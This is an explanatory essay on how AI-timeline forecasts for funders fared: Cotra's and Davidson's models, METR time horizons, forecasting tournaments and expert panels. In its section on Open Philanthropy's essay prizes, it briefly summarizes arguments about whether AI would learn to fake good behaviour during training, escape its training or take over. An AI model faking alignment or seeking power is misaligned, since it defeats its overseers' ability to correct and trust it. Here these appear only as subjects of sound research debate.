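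Cotra had predicted in January 2026 that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a likely range of 15 to 40 hours. Within weeks a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored about 12 hours, up from five for its predecessor. Cotra then called her forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), but warned that the true figure for Opus 4.6 could be anywhere from 5 to 66 hours. The November result is close to her original median of 24 hours after all, although METR had changed the tasks by then.

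METR's time horizon measures the length of tasks a model can complete, whereas Cotra's effective horizon length concerns how often a model gets feedback during training. A model trained with feedback every few minutes might still be able to do a week's work.

Alexander treats the two as the same. He argues that Cotra's short-horizon anchor must be wrong because AI can already do tasks that take people seconds and is still not AGI. But that anchor assumes a training run of about 10<sup>31</sup> FLOP in 2020 terms, which by the estimate above nobody has yet reached. If anything, METR's results support the anchor, because they show that models can learn to do day-long tasks without feedback that takes years to arrive.

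The results also show the weakness that made Cotra consider longer horizons. Developers have made their fastest gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check an answer immediately. They have more trouble training a model to choose a research direction, because it may take months to learn whether the choice was good. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

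Ordinary work is harder for AI than METR's checkable tasks suggest. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch sets for employees. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared estimates based on METR's chart with data from inside two AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured in its own work, and 41 times as long as Google's. A funder who took "27 hours" to describe what AI can do in any office would be badly misled.

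The feedback in Davidson's model has meanwhile become measurable. METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), a group that includes Kokotajlo, say in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they had thought such a large effect very unlikely by then, with less than a 4% chance even in their most aggressive model. They now expect AI to surpass human AI researchers in 2027, and they give a 35–65% chance that it will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. They published quickly and warned of possible errors. Their forecast also relies heavily on METR's estimate for Anthropic alone, and METR thought the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate.

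### Why the 2040s remain possible

Even if that forecast is right, transformative AI may not arrive in 2028. Cotra's test is tenfold faster economic growth, setting aside delays caused by reluctance or regulation. But factories, power stations and robots take time to build, and AI that can do all office work may not be enough to produce that growth. Transformative AI in this strict sense could still arrive in the 2040s.

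Crox and Alexander could therefore score only the inputs to the forecast, since we don't yet know when transformative AI will arrive. Cotra's model gave a 10% chance of it arriving by 2031, so an arrival that year would be only modest evidence against the model.

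## What can be forecast from the mere fact that AGI has not been built yet?

Open Philanthropy also wanted a forecast that relied on far less technical detail than biological anchors did. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College launched AI as a field. Each year, this person learned only how many researchers and how much computing power the field used, and whether anyone had built AGI. Davidson asked what probability this person should have given in 2021 to AGI being built by the end of 2036. He chose 2036 so that readers could compare the answer with Karnofsky's 2016 forecast of at least a 10% chance within 20 years.

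### Laplace's rule of succession

The simplest answer comes from a rule that Pierre-Simon Laplace devised for someone who knows nothing about the sun except that it has risen every day so far. Laplace treated each day as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and assumed at the start that every chance from 0 to 1 was equally likely. If all *n* trials so far have failed, the chance that the next one succeeds is

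1/(*n* + 2)

This is the share of successes one would have seen after adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record.

AI research went 64 years without producing AGI between 1956 and 2020, so Laplace's rule of succession gives a 1/66 chance of AGI in 2021. The chance of failing every year from 2021 through 2036 is 65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81, which simplifies to 65/81, or about 80%. The rule therefore gives about a 20% chance of AGI by the end of 2036.

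Davidson thought this far too high. Before any failures, the formula gives a 1/2 chance of success in the first year, so the researchers at Dartmouth should have expected AGI within a year with 50% probability and within ten years with 91%. Ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year, and anyone could have known that in 1956. Laplace's rule leaves this out, so only the failures since then lower its estimate. The estimate for the early years also depends on an arbitrary choice of how long a trial lasts. With a trial every month instead of every year, the chance of success within ten years rises from 91% to 99%.

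### A lower starting chance

Davidson replaced Laplace's 1/2 with a first-trial probability, *f*, that the forecaster chooses. After *n* failures,

chance in the next trial = 1/(1/*f* + *n*)

His central value was *f* = 1/300, which implies a 25% chance of success in the first hundred years. After 64 failures the chance for the next year is 1/364, and the chance for the 16 years to 2036 is

1 − (363/364 × 364/365 × … × 378/379) = 1 − 363/379 ≈ 4.2%

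A forecaster who counts in months can choose a smaller *f* that keeps the chance over a century at 25%, so the unit no longer matters.

In this example, 64 years of failure reduced the yearly chance only from 0.33% to 0.27%, because someone who expected AGI to take centuries should not be surprised that it doesn't exist yet. Davidson concluded that the failure so far cannot by itself justify putting the chance of AGI by 2036 much below 5%. A figure that low must come mainly from a starting assumption, as of 1956, that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years, or from evidence he left out.

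The full formula replaces *n* with *n*/*v*, where *v* sets how quickly failures should change the forecaster's estimate. If *f* is 1/100, 50 failures lower the yearly chance to 1/600 when *v* is 0.1, which Davidson found too large a change, and to 1/105 when *v* is 10, which he found too small. He therefore favoured values between 0.5 and 1. Within that range, the 4.2% falls no lower than 3.6%.

The starting year also matters little if *f* is low. Starting in 2000, when a computer as powerful as a brain first cost about $1 billion, gives a 4.8% chance of AGI by 2036. Counting every year since 5000 BC, on the grounds that people have tried to automate their work since ancient times, cuts the chance to 0.2%, but technology advanced very slowly for most of that period. When Davidson weighted each year by its technological progress, the years before 1956 amounted to only 139 trials, and the chance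 was 3.1%.

### Choosing the first-trial probability

The forecast therefore depends almost entirely on *f*. Davidson estimated *f* from four reference classes, which are groups of past or present projects that resemble the search for AGI in some way.

| Reference class | Reasoning | Value of *f* |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | Eleven successes took a median of 75 years | Above 1/3000; cautious estimate 1/300, optimistic estimate 1/50 |
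| High-impact technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | A high *f* for all of them would predict an implausible number of breakthroughs each decade | Below 1/100, perhaps below 1/300 |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | There have been perhaps two, and AGI is less likely than a transformative technology of any kind | Below 1/130 |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | AI Impacts found that mathematicians solve about one in 170 open conjectures each year | About 1/170 |

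Davidson considered the first class the most informative and the conjectures the least, although the conjectures had the best data. He settled on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100 and a central value of 1/300, "perhaps higher", without using a formula to combine the four classes.

That central value leans toward caution because it equals the cautious estimate from the first class, which already allows for the failed projects that a list of successes omits. Using the conjectures' 1/170 instead would raise the chance of AGI by 2036 from 4.2% to 6.4%. Davidson's full range for *f* gives chances from 1.5% to 8.9%.

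### Counting researchers and computation

A calendar year is a crude measure of effort, because far more people worked on AI in 2020 than in 1960. Davidson therefore also defined a trial as a 1% increase in the total number of researcher-years so far. He used percentages because he was unsure even of the order of magnitude of the effort required. If each researcher-year counted equally and the field grew quickly, most of the probability of success would fall within a period of about 20 years, which would imply far more confidence about the date than he had.

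Under this definition, a field that grows at a steady rate has the same number of trials every year, and a faster-growing field has more. The number of researchers in the United States grew by an average of 4.3% a year between 1930 and 2014. Davidson put the growth of AI research at about 11%, judging by the number of published papers. Each year of AI research therefore counts as roughly two and a half ordinary years. The 64 past years become 160 failures, the next 16 become 40 trials, and the chance by 2036 is

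40/(299 + 160 + 40) ≈ 8%

For the third definition, a trial is a 1% increase in the computation used for the largest AI system so far. Davidson estimated *f* for these trials in several ways, one using the image classifier study that Cotra also used. Over seven years, better algorithms had the same effect as doubling computation five and a half times, while total research effort roughly doubled. Davidson therefore treated one doubling of research as equal to about five doublings of computation. This gave a 7% chance of AGI by 2036 if the largest training run cost $100 million by then, and 13% if it cost $100 billion.

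Davidson's other methods borrowed from biological anchors. In one, AGI takes at least 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP, enough to run a brain for the two weeks developers might need for testing, and has an 80% chance of taking no more than the 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP used by evolution. Spreading that 80% evenly over the twenty tenfold increases in between gives each a 4% chance. GPT-3 had already used up nearly three of them without producing AGI, which raises the chance for each of the rest to about 4.5%. Another 3.3 tenfold increases by 2036 would give 15%, and 6.3 would give 28%. Davidson averaged four methods and two spending forecasts to get 15%.

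| What counts as a trial | Low | Central | High | High, with a late start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| 1% more researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| 1% more computation | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

### The combined forecast

Davidson combined the definitions by giving each a starting weight, and also gave some weight to AGI being impossible. He then reduced the weight of any definition that had made AGI by 2020 likely. Suppose one definition implied a 50% chance of no AGI by 2020 and another implied 25%. If they started with equal weights, they would end with two-thirds and one-third.

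| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-trial probability for a calendar year | 1/1000 | 1/300 | 1/100 |
| Starting weight on calendar years | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Starting weight on researcher-years | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Starting weight on computation | 0% | 30% | 40% |
| Starting weight on AGI being impossible | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| **AGI by 2036** | 1% | 8% | 18% |
| **AGI by 2100** | 5% | 20% | 35% |

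The high estimate also puts most of its weight on a late start, which excludes most of the past failures that would lower it. Davidson chose the weights by intuition and published an online tool that lets readers enter their own.

According to Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), an illustrated explainer, the central forecast reaches only 11% by 2050, and its median falls after 2100. (The explainer gives *f* as 4%, apparently confusing it with the chance by 2036.)

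The figure for 2100 is less reliable than the one for 2036. For his central projection, Davidson assumed that the cost of the largest training run would reach $1 billion in 2036 and then stop rising, and that growth in the number of researchers would slow to 4% a year. Cotra expected a $1 billion run by 2025, and her spending forecast has held up well, so developers probably reached Davidson's limit about a decade early.

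### Does AI research consist of trials?

Readers objected most strongly to the assumption that every trial has the same chance of success. One commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* called it "obvious nonsense", arguing that thousands of inventors in ancient Greece could have worked for centuries without producing an electric light bulb. In the commenter's view, an invention has almost no chance until its prerequisites are in place, and soon afterwards it becomes nearly inevitable. Another commenter replied that Thomas Edison found his filament by trying thousands of materials, each with a similar chance of working. The first answered that Edison's search was only the last part of nearly a century of work on electric lighting.

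Davidson agreed that a constant chance is unrealistic, and tested a model in which AGI requires several independent breakthroughs. Success is then almost impossible in the first years, becomes more likely over the following decades, and slowly becomes less likely again. He kept the chance of success in the first century at about 25%, so only the shape of the forecast changed. Requiring two breakthroughs gave a 5.4% chance of AGI by 2036, and requiring a hundred gave 6.9%, compared with 4.2% in the simple model. These figures are higher because the model moves probability from the 1950s and 1960s to later decades.

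This reply works for a forecaster who doesn't know how close the prerequisites are. If the threshold could be ten years away or a thousand, the forecaster should spread the probability over a long period, even if early attempts had no chance. The reply fails for someone who knows something about the remaining steps. For example, if three independent breakthroughs were still missing in 2020, and researchers had been attempting each of them since 1956, even Laplace's generous rule would give only a 0.8% chance of achieving all three by 2036.

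The same commenter doubted that a "first trial" of AGI research means anything. A forecaster doesn't really need one to get Davidson's numbers, since they can start from a 25% chance of AGI within a century and work back to *f*, but they must then defend the 25%.

### Weak analogies

Davidson called all his arguments for *f* "fairly weak" and said that a reasonable person's estimate could differ from his by a factor of three or more in either direction. He chose the four classes because he could get numbers from them, and did not claim they were the most relevant. His reviewers suggested others, including ancient ambitions such as immortality and turning lead into gold, and the time from the first idea of a technology to a working version. He did not calculate *f* for these, but a class with many ancient failures would presumably lower it.

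The classes also have vague boundaries. Words such as "ambitious" and "serious" leave room for disagreement about what belongs, and Davidson admitted that his judgments might have been the same for a slightly easier or harder goal than AGI. That is a real weakness when the survey dates for two similar milestones differ by some 70 years. Robin Hanson, an economist who reviewed a draft, criticized its presentation in *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2020), contrasting ideal mathematical papers, which state their assumptions at the start, with papers whose readers must dig for them.

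Testing the method against history would have helped more than adding another reference class. Davidson suggested listing the technologies that people in 1920 expected to matter in the twentieth century and checking whether his method would have given them sensible probabilities. He left this for future research, so the report contains no evidence that events the method gives an 8% chance happen about 8% of the time.

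### Evidence of progress

The person in isolation never learns what AI can do, and Davidson conceded that some readers would consider AI's capabilities the most important evidence. Leaving out that evidence made his near-term probabilities too high, because the AI of 2020 was clearly not about to match people at everything. When he assumed that AGI would not arrive by 2025, his central estimate for 2036 fell from 8.0% to 4.6%.

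With calendar years as trials and *f* = 1/300, six more years without AGI bring the number of failures to 70 by 2026 and leave ten trials before 2036, so the chance of AGI by 2036 falls to 10/379, or 2.6%. The formula counts each year of rapid progress as one more failure, whereas Lifland and colleagues took the same progress as a reason to expect advanced AI within a few years.

Faster progress in algorithms made Cotra's date look too late, but it can lower the probability of AGI in this part of Davidson's forecast. If efficiency triples every year, seven years of research save as much computation as about eleven doublings, twice the number that Davidson used. With research effort growing as he assumed, each doubling of computation would then count for only half as much. For a similar value, his own results fall from 7% to 4% with low spending and from 13% to 8% with high spending.

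Davidson warned that his method stops being useful once better evidence exists, just as nobody needs a prior for the next iPhone's release date once Apple has announced it. His numbers for 2036 are now of little use to a funder, but his argument that decades of failure are weak evidence about the next decade is still sound, because it depends on how surprising the failures were, not on any particular estimate of *f*.

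### Alongside biological anchors and economic growth

Davidson meant his forecast as a starting point that readers would adjust for other evidence. Readers who found Cotra's report or the surveys convincing should move toward those probabilities. Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy gave an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and Cotra's gave 18%, about a factor of two apart, but their probabilities for 2100 differed by a factor of four. A commenter in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* recalled Cotra's biological anchors report as the foundation's only one with a median about 30 years away.

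Davidson's and Cotra's forecasts were not fully independent checks on each other. Davidson took his forecasts of computing prices from Cotra's draft, and most of the starting weight he gave to computation relied on her estimate for evolution or Carlsmith's for the brain. Without those methods, his central figure would have been lower. He also gave no rule for how far to move from one forecast toward the other. Karnofsky used both reports in his own forecast but did not say how much weight each received, as *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI Timelines* points out. Six of the nine analyses linked in his summary came from Open Philanthropy.

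Economic history was a third outside check. In many economic models, machines that can replace human workers make growth speed up, so a reason to expect faster growth is also some reason to expect AGI, and a reason to expect steady growth counts against it. Roodman's 2020 model extrapolates from the long history of world output, and many models of this kind predict much faster growth this century. However, output per person in the United States has grown at a very steady rate for 150 years. Davidson examined this question in his 2021 report on growth. Whether the evidence points toward AGI or against it depends on which period of history a forecaster extrapolates from, so it could shift a funder's estimate somewhat but could not provide a date.

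## How well did the outsiders whom funders paid do?

Open Philanthropy's analysts wrote about dates decades away, but the foundation also paid outsiders to forecast AI progress over the next few years, so that their forecasts could soon be checked. Most of these forecasters did badly on the most important questions because AI improved faster than they expected. Funders later offered prizes for essays that might change the funders' forecasts, and all six winning essays argued for later dates or less danger.

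### The Hypermind contest

In 2019, Open Philanthropy paid the forecasting site Metaculus for a set of forecasts of AI progress. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) reports that the same questions also ran on Hypermind, a site that pays forecasters for accuracy.

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, used Hypermind for a new contest. He later said in a comment on *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* that Open Philanthropy had funded it, probably by paying Hypermind directly. Another commenter had searched the foundation's AI grants for Steinhardt's name and found none that matched the contest, so grant lists can omit such spending.

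The contest had four main questions, each with a $5,000 prize pool. For each question, forecasters had to predict the best score that any AI system would have achieved on a particular test by June 30 of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. One test, MATH, consists of problems from mathematics competitions, and another, MMLU, consists of multiple-choice exam questions from high school to postgraduate level. The other two involved recognising actions in short videos and identifying images altered to fool the software. In *AI forecasting one year in*, Steinhardt (2022) compared the first forecasts with the results.

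| Test | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | about 68% |
| Video recognition | 73.0% | somewhat higher |
| Altered images | 70.4% | somewhat lower |

The best MATH score was 6.9% when the contest opened. The forecasters expected AI to pass 50% in 2025, which Steinhardt had thought surprisingly fast. Google's model Minerva passed 50% in 2022. Google happened to release the result on the day the question closed, so a one-day delay would have made the forecast for 2022 look much better, but not the forecast for 2025.

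Forecasters submitted whole probability distributions, and the MATH and MMLU results both fell far out in the upper tails. This may be partly because Hypermind's software limited how wide a distribution could be. Eli Lifland, a forecaster with a strong record, thought there was a 40% chance that his range would have included the MMLU result without this limit. He thought the limit made little difference for MATH, where his forecast was even further off than the crowd's.

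Steinhardt also paid a respected forecasting group, Samotsvety, about $2,500 to predict the MATH score in 2026, and let it submit a distribution of any shape. The group gave only about a 25% chance that the best score in 2026 would be higher than Minerva's 2022 score. Researchers in the field had probably expected even less progress. At least one person had told Steinhardt's team that the MATH test was pointless because its problems were so far beyond existing models.

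The better forecasters learned quickly. In July 2022, just after the Minerva result, Steinhardt published predictions for the following June. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt 2023) reports that the best MATH score reached 69.6%, close to the middle of his distribution, and that the MMLU result was also well within his range. The Metaculus crowd did slightly better than him. Hypermind's forecasters did reasonably well on MATH but again missed badly on MMLU. Their median MMLU forecast in summer 2022 was 72.5%, although Steinhardt had pointed out that combining two published methods should already give about 74%.

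Steinhardt ranked Hypermind last, behind the AI experts and superforecasters in a larger tournament. His ranking covers only two tests, and he had entered the competition himself. The tournament also had no questions about 2023, so he had to judge its participants against what Metaculus then expected for 2024. But the improvement after 2022 is clear, which suggests that skilled people can forecast a test score a year ahead once they have seen how fast it is rising. They were much worse at foreseeing the jump, the kind of change that a funder worried about early arrival most needs to know about in advance.

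### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy has funded, ran the larger tournament from June to October 2022. The participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on threats such as AI, pandemics and nuclear war. They forecast alone, then in separate teams of superforecasters and experts, then in mixed teams, and finally after reading another team's arguments. The institute offered prizes for persuasive explanations as well as accuracy because it wanted to know whether people who disagreed about these threats could change one another's minds.

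*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that experts were more pessimistic than the outsiders, especially about AI, and that four months of discussion did not change either group's views much.

Some of the questions won't have known answers for decades. For those, the institute rewarded participants for predicting what other skilled forecasters would answer. This method gives participants a reason to think carefully, but no extra reward for being right when the group is wrong.

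#### The cost of the largest training run

One question was how much developers would spend on computation for the largest AI experiment. The superforecasters' median forecasts were $35 million by the end of 2024, $100 million by 2030 and $300 million by 2050. By December 2024, Metaculus' *Forecast 2025 With Future Perfect* showed a result of $178 million for a similar question about the most expensive training run. That is about five times the superforecasters' 2024 figure and well above their 2030 figure. If spending in 2025 was close to the $1 billion Cotra had forecast, it passed the superforecasters' 2050 figure about 25 years early.

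The superforecasters' numbers imply that spending would double only about three times in 26 years, or once every 8.4 years. Hadshar explains that many of them took the current cost of training and multiplied it by a modest amount, whereas Cotra worked out what a large company could afford if it expected a transformative model. Some teams argued that costs had been stable at around $10 million and that a shortage of training data would keep models small. Experts started with higher figures than the superforecasters but lowered them during the discussion, so the discussion made their forecasts on this question worse.

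Hadshar replaced the inputs for chip prices, spending and algorithms in Cotra's model with the superforecasters' predictions, but kept Cotra's estimates of training computation.

| | Cotra's inputs | Superforecasters' inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Years for spending to double | 2.5 | 8.4 |
| Years for the price of computation to halve | 2.5 | 4.1 |
| Years for better algorithms to halve the requirement | 2 to 3.5 | 1.6 |
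| Chance that training is affordable by 2050 | 46% | 20% |
| Median for transformative AI | 2050 | about 2090 |

Most of the 40-year difference comes from forecasts of spending growth and, to a lesser extent, of how fast chip prices fall. The outside forecasters were closer to the truth than Cotra on algorithms, although their question concerned only image classification. The comparison of chip prices is less fair to them, because they had to forecast retail prices, while Cotra allowed for the discounts that large buyers get.

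A funder who paid for this outside check on Cotra's report could have moved its median 40 years in the wrong direction. In 2022, Cotra became less confident that a developer would spend $1 billion on a training run by 2025, but her original forecast on this was better than her revision.

#### Test scores and the Mathematical Olympiad

The Forecasting Research Institute scored the tournament's short-range questions in 2025. Its analysis, summarised in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, includes the probabilities participants had given to four AI results that later occurred. QuALITY is a test of reading comprehension.

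| Result | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts' forecasts implied an expected total of about one of these four results, and the superforecasters' implied less than half of one. The results are closely related, and someone who underestimated language models in general would have missed all four, so they do not count as four separate failures.

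The Olympiad forecast later came up in the argument over Open Philanthropy's judgment. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky cited superforecasters who had supposedly given a 1% chance of AI winning gold by 2025. A commenter who looked up the tournament report replied that the superforecasters' 5th percentile date was 2025, so they must have given at least a 5% chance.

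Neither number matches the institute's own score of 2.3%. Participants entered only a few percentiles, so anyone who wants a probability for a particular date has to estimate the curve between or beyond them. A different estimation method, or a different cut-off date within 2025, might explain the gap between 2.3% and 5%. The institute's summary gives 1% as the superforecasters' estimate for a different question, whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Yudkowsky may have confused the two questions or been thinking of another forecast.

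His figure was therefore too low by a factor of two to five, but the superforecasters still considered the event very unlikely. Paul Christiano, one of Cotra's technical advisers, had given 8%, about the same as the tournament's experts, and Yudkowsky had given 16%. They all thought gold by 2025 was improbable, but a funder relying on 16% would have had more reason to prepare than one relying on 2.3%.

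#### Were they just bad forecasters?

The superforecasters and the experts both expected clean energy technology to advance much faster than it did. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. The superforecasters also expected 32 times as much carbon dioxide to be removed from the air by machines in 2024 as machines actually removed. General caution about technology cannot explain why the participants overestimated progress in clean energy but underestimated it in AI, so they probably had a particular blind spot about AI.

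Across the 38 questions settled so far, superforecasters and experts in the relevant field were about equally accurate, and both groups did far better than educated members of the public. But the typical participant did no better than two simple formulas, one that assumes no change and one that extends the current trend. Combining everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a good deal. The combined forecast may have beaten the no-change formula, but it did not beat the trend formula. Many of the questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events, which suits simple formulas, but a funder could still have extended the trends at almost no cost.

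The tournament also did not show whose long-range forecasts deserve trust. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between how accurate participants were on the settled questions and how much danger they expected by 2100, so a funder would have learned very little about AI risk by adopting the views of the best short-range forecasters.

Some of the long-range answers were also inconsistent. In a survey at the end of the tournament, according to Hadshar, the median superforecaster gave a 3.75% chance that annual growth in the world economy would exceed 15% by 2070. On a separate question, superforecasters gave a 3% chance that it would do so by 2100, although anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100. The experts made the same mistake, with 16% by 2070 and 10% by 2100. Both groups, like the researchers in the surveys, seem to have answered each question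 separately.

### The expert panel

In the summer of 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute began monthly surveys about AI's abilities, adoption and effects. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) is the project's first full report. The panel has more than 300 experts and 60 superforecasters, and the institute also surveys about 1,400 members of the public. Because the institute asks the same people repeatedly, it can see who changes their mind, which it couldn't do with a new sample each time.

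The Forecasting Research Institute misreported a forecast in its first LEAP results. It said that experts gave a 23% chance to a scenario of rapid AI progress by 2030. In the comments on *Introducing LEAP*, readers objected that the question had asked something else. Panelists had estimated what share of their fellow panelists would choose that scenario in 2030 as the best description of events. Someone who was certain that progress would be moderate, but expected 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario, would also have answered 23%. The institute accepted the objection and revised both the report and the announcement.

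In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters when they expected AGI. Its definition required a commercially available system that could outperform nine out of ten professionals at 90% or more of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of a human worker. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a median date of 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters.

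These dates are also easy to misread, because they assume that AGI arrives this century. Panelists first gave the probability that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed, and the median was 80%. They then said when, supposing that it happened. Multiplying the two answers gives a rough timeline without that assumption:

| Experts' forecast of AGI by | If it arrives before 2100 | Overall |
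|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

The overall chance of AGI reaches 50% in about 2057, though this is only approximate because it treats the median answers as if one person had given them all. The experts' forecast is therefore later than Cotra's from 2020, even though progress over six years was faster than she had assumed and the definition of AGI leaves out physical work. The experts still put the chance of AGI within 13 years at 20%, which is large enough to matter to a funder.

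Respondents to the same survey also forecast the longest METR time horizon at the end of 2026, based on tasks that a model completes 80% of the time rather than the usual 50%. The longest such horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20. The experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours, and the superforecasters' was 3.5. On May 8, before the survey had closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, so most of the increase that the panel had expected over eight months had happened in less than three weeks.

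The experts also gave the 80% horizon an even chance of reaching eight hours by 2030, and the superforecasters gave it the same chance by 2028. If the horizon has kept doubling every 3.6 months, the rate METR reported in November for its usual measure, it would have passed eight hours in about October 2026.

Superforecasters are no longer more sceptical than the experts on these questions. Their answers also changed more than the experts' did when the institute repeated a 2025 question about how much AI will have changed society by 2040. In 2025, superforecasters most often compared AI with the most important technology of a decade, such as credit cards. Nine months later, they most often compared it with the most important technology of a century, such as electricity. Most individuals changed their answers only a little. The institute's later surveys have covered other subjects, including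 the risk of an AI catastrophe. It is too early to judge the panel's long-range forecasts.

### Prizes for changing a funder's mind

Funders have also offered prizes for arguments. In September 2022 the FTX Future Fund offered a top prize of $1.5 million for arguments that changed its probabilities about AI. The fund awarded prizes based on what its staff came to believe, because it could not wait until 2043 to see who was right. A wrong argument that persuaded them would have earned as much as a correct one. FTX collapsed that November, and nobody won the large prizes.

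Open Philanthropy ran a smaller contest in 2023, with prizes totalling $225,000. A commenter on LessWrong thought it did so only because the Future Fund had started a contest and then collapsed. Entrants could write about the chance of AGI by 2043 or the chance that AGI would cause an existential catastrophe. Open Philanthropy's *AI Worldviews Contest Winners* (2023) describes the aim as finding "novel considerations that could influence our views", so an essay could win without changing anyone's probabilities.

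| Winners | Prize | Argument | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow | $50,000 | Low interest rates show that investors do not expect transformative AI within 30 years | Later |
| Quintin Pope | $50,000 | The sudden rise of human abilities is no reason to expect AI to escape its training in a sudden leap | Less danger |
| David Wheaton | $37,500 | AI is very unlikely to learn to fake good behaviour during training | Less danger |
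| Zach Freitas-Groff | $37,500 | The record of comparable events suggests a low starting probability for an AI takeover | Less danger |
| Michael Cohen | $25,000 | AI trained only to imitate people would probably not threaten human survival | Less danger |
| Alex Bates | $25,000 | Allowing for uncertainty about each step toward catastrophe makes a low risk the most likely case | Less danger |

Only the essay by Halperin, Mazlish and Chow was mainly about timelines. It used a standard economic model in which the real interest rate (the rate after inflation) is

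*r* = *ρ* + *θg*

Here *ρ* is how impatient people are, *g* is how fast they expect their consumption to grow, and *θ* is how quickly extra money loses its value to them as they get richer. If *ρ* is 1%, *θ* is 1 and people expect 2% growth a year, the interest rate is 3%. If they expect 30% growth, the rate is 31%, because people who expect to be rich soon see little point in saving and borrow instead. People who expect AI to kill them also have little reason to save, which raises *ρ*. Long-term interest rates should therefore rise as soon as investors expect AI to make people much richer or to kill them. Long-term real rates were low in early 2023, so investors evidently expected neither.

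The argument is good evidence about what investors believed, but a funder has to decide how much investors know. Halperin, Mazlish and Chow acknowledged that anyone who was sure the market was wrong could try to profit from it. According to a commenter in the LessWrong discussion, some of Open Philanthropy's advisers earned unusually high returns by betting on faster AI progress than markets expected. Their success suggests that investors had missed something about the next few years, though it doesn't show that transformative AI is near.

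The four essays in the middle of the table are harder to score because they concerned whether AI would be dangerous, and faster progress toward AGI does not refute any of them. Pope, for example, was answering people who compare AI training with human evolution. Human abilities grew very quickly once people could pass knowledge on to their children, and people then began to pursue goals that evolution had not selected for, such as sex with contraception. Pope argued that the leap happened because culture let each generation build on the last, and that AI training has no similar bottleneck whose removal would cause such a leap.

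Joe Carlsmith had estimated the risk from power-seeking AI by multiplying the probabilities of several steps, all of which had to happen. Bates replaced each single probability with a range. Suppose there are two steps, and each one's true probability is equally likely to be 10% or 90%. The average risk is 25%, the same as if both probabilities were 50%. But the four equally likely combinations give risks of 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%, so the risk is below 10% three times out of four. Bates concluded that the risk is probably low, with a smaller chance that it is very high.

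The 25% average may still be the right number for a funder deciding how much to spend. Bates's result is more useful for deciding what to study, because finding out which of the four worlds we live in would be very valuable.

The judges said little about changing their minds, and they published no revised probabilities. When they announced the winners, they said that they did not endorse every argument in the essays, and that they had sometimes liked an essay for arguing clearly for a conclusion they rejected. The commenter who described the contest's origins had the impression that Open Philanthropy was not excited about the entries.

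Yudkowsky complained that the winners all argued in the direction he thought wrong, and said that anyone who understood Open Philanthropy could have predicted it. Whatever the reason, the contest did not warn the foundation that its timelines might be too long. In hindsight, that warning was the most useful thing the prize money could have bought.

### From opinions to measurement

In November 2023, three months after the awards, Open Philanthropy invited proposals for benchmarks of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with many steps, such as finding and fixing a bug in a large program. It later spent about $25 million on these benchmarks, more than 100 times what it had paid the essayists and more than it had given Epoch AI by the end of 2025. Such benchmarks are expensive because researchers have to design realistic tasks, build a safe environment for the agent, and often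 pay skilled people to do the same tasks for comparison.

Cotra, who led the foundation's technical AI safety grantmaking in 2024, has described how little people's stated timelines can mean. She told 80,000 Hours about a conference panel in New York where seven or eight of the ten or so speakers thought AI would more likely than not be able to do everything humans can by 2030. Eight of the speakers also thought AI would create more jobs than it destroyed over the next ten years. When she pressed some of them, they switched to a much weaker idea of AGI and said it had in a sense already arrived.

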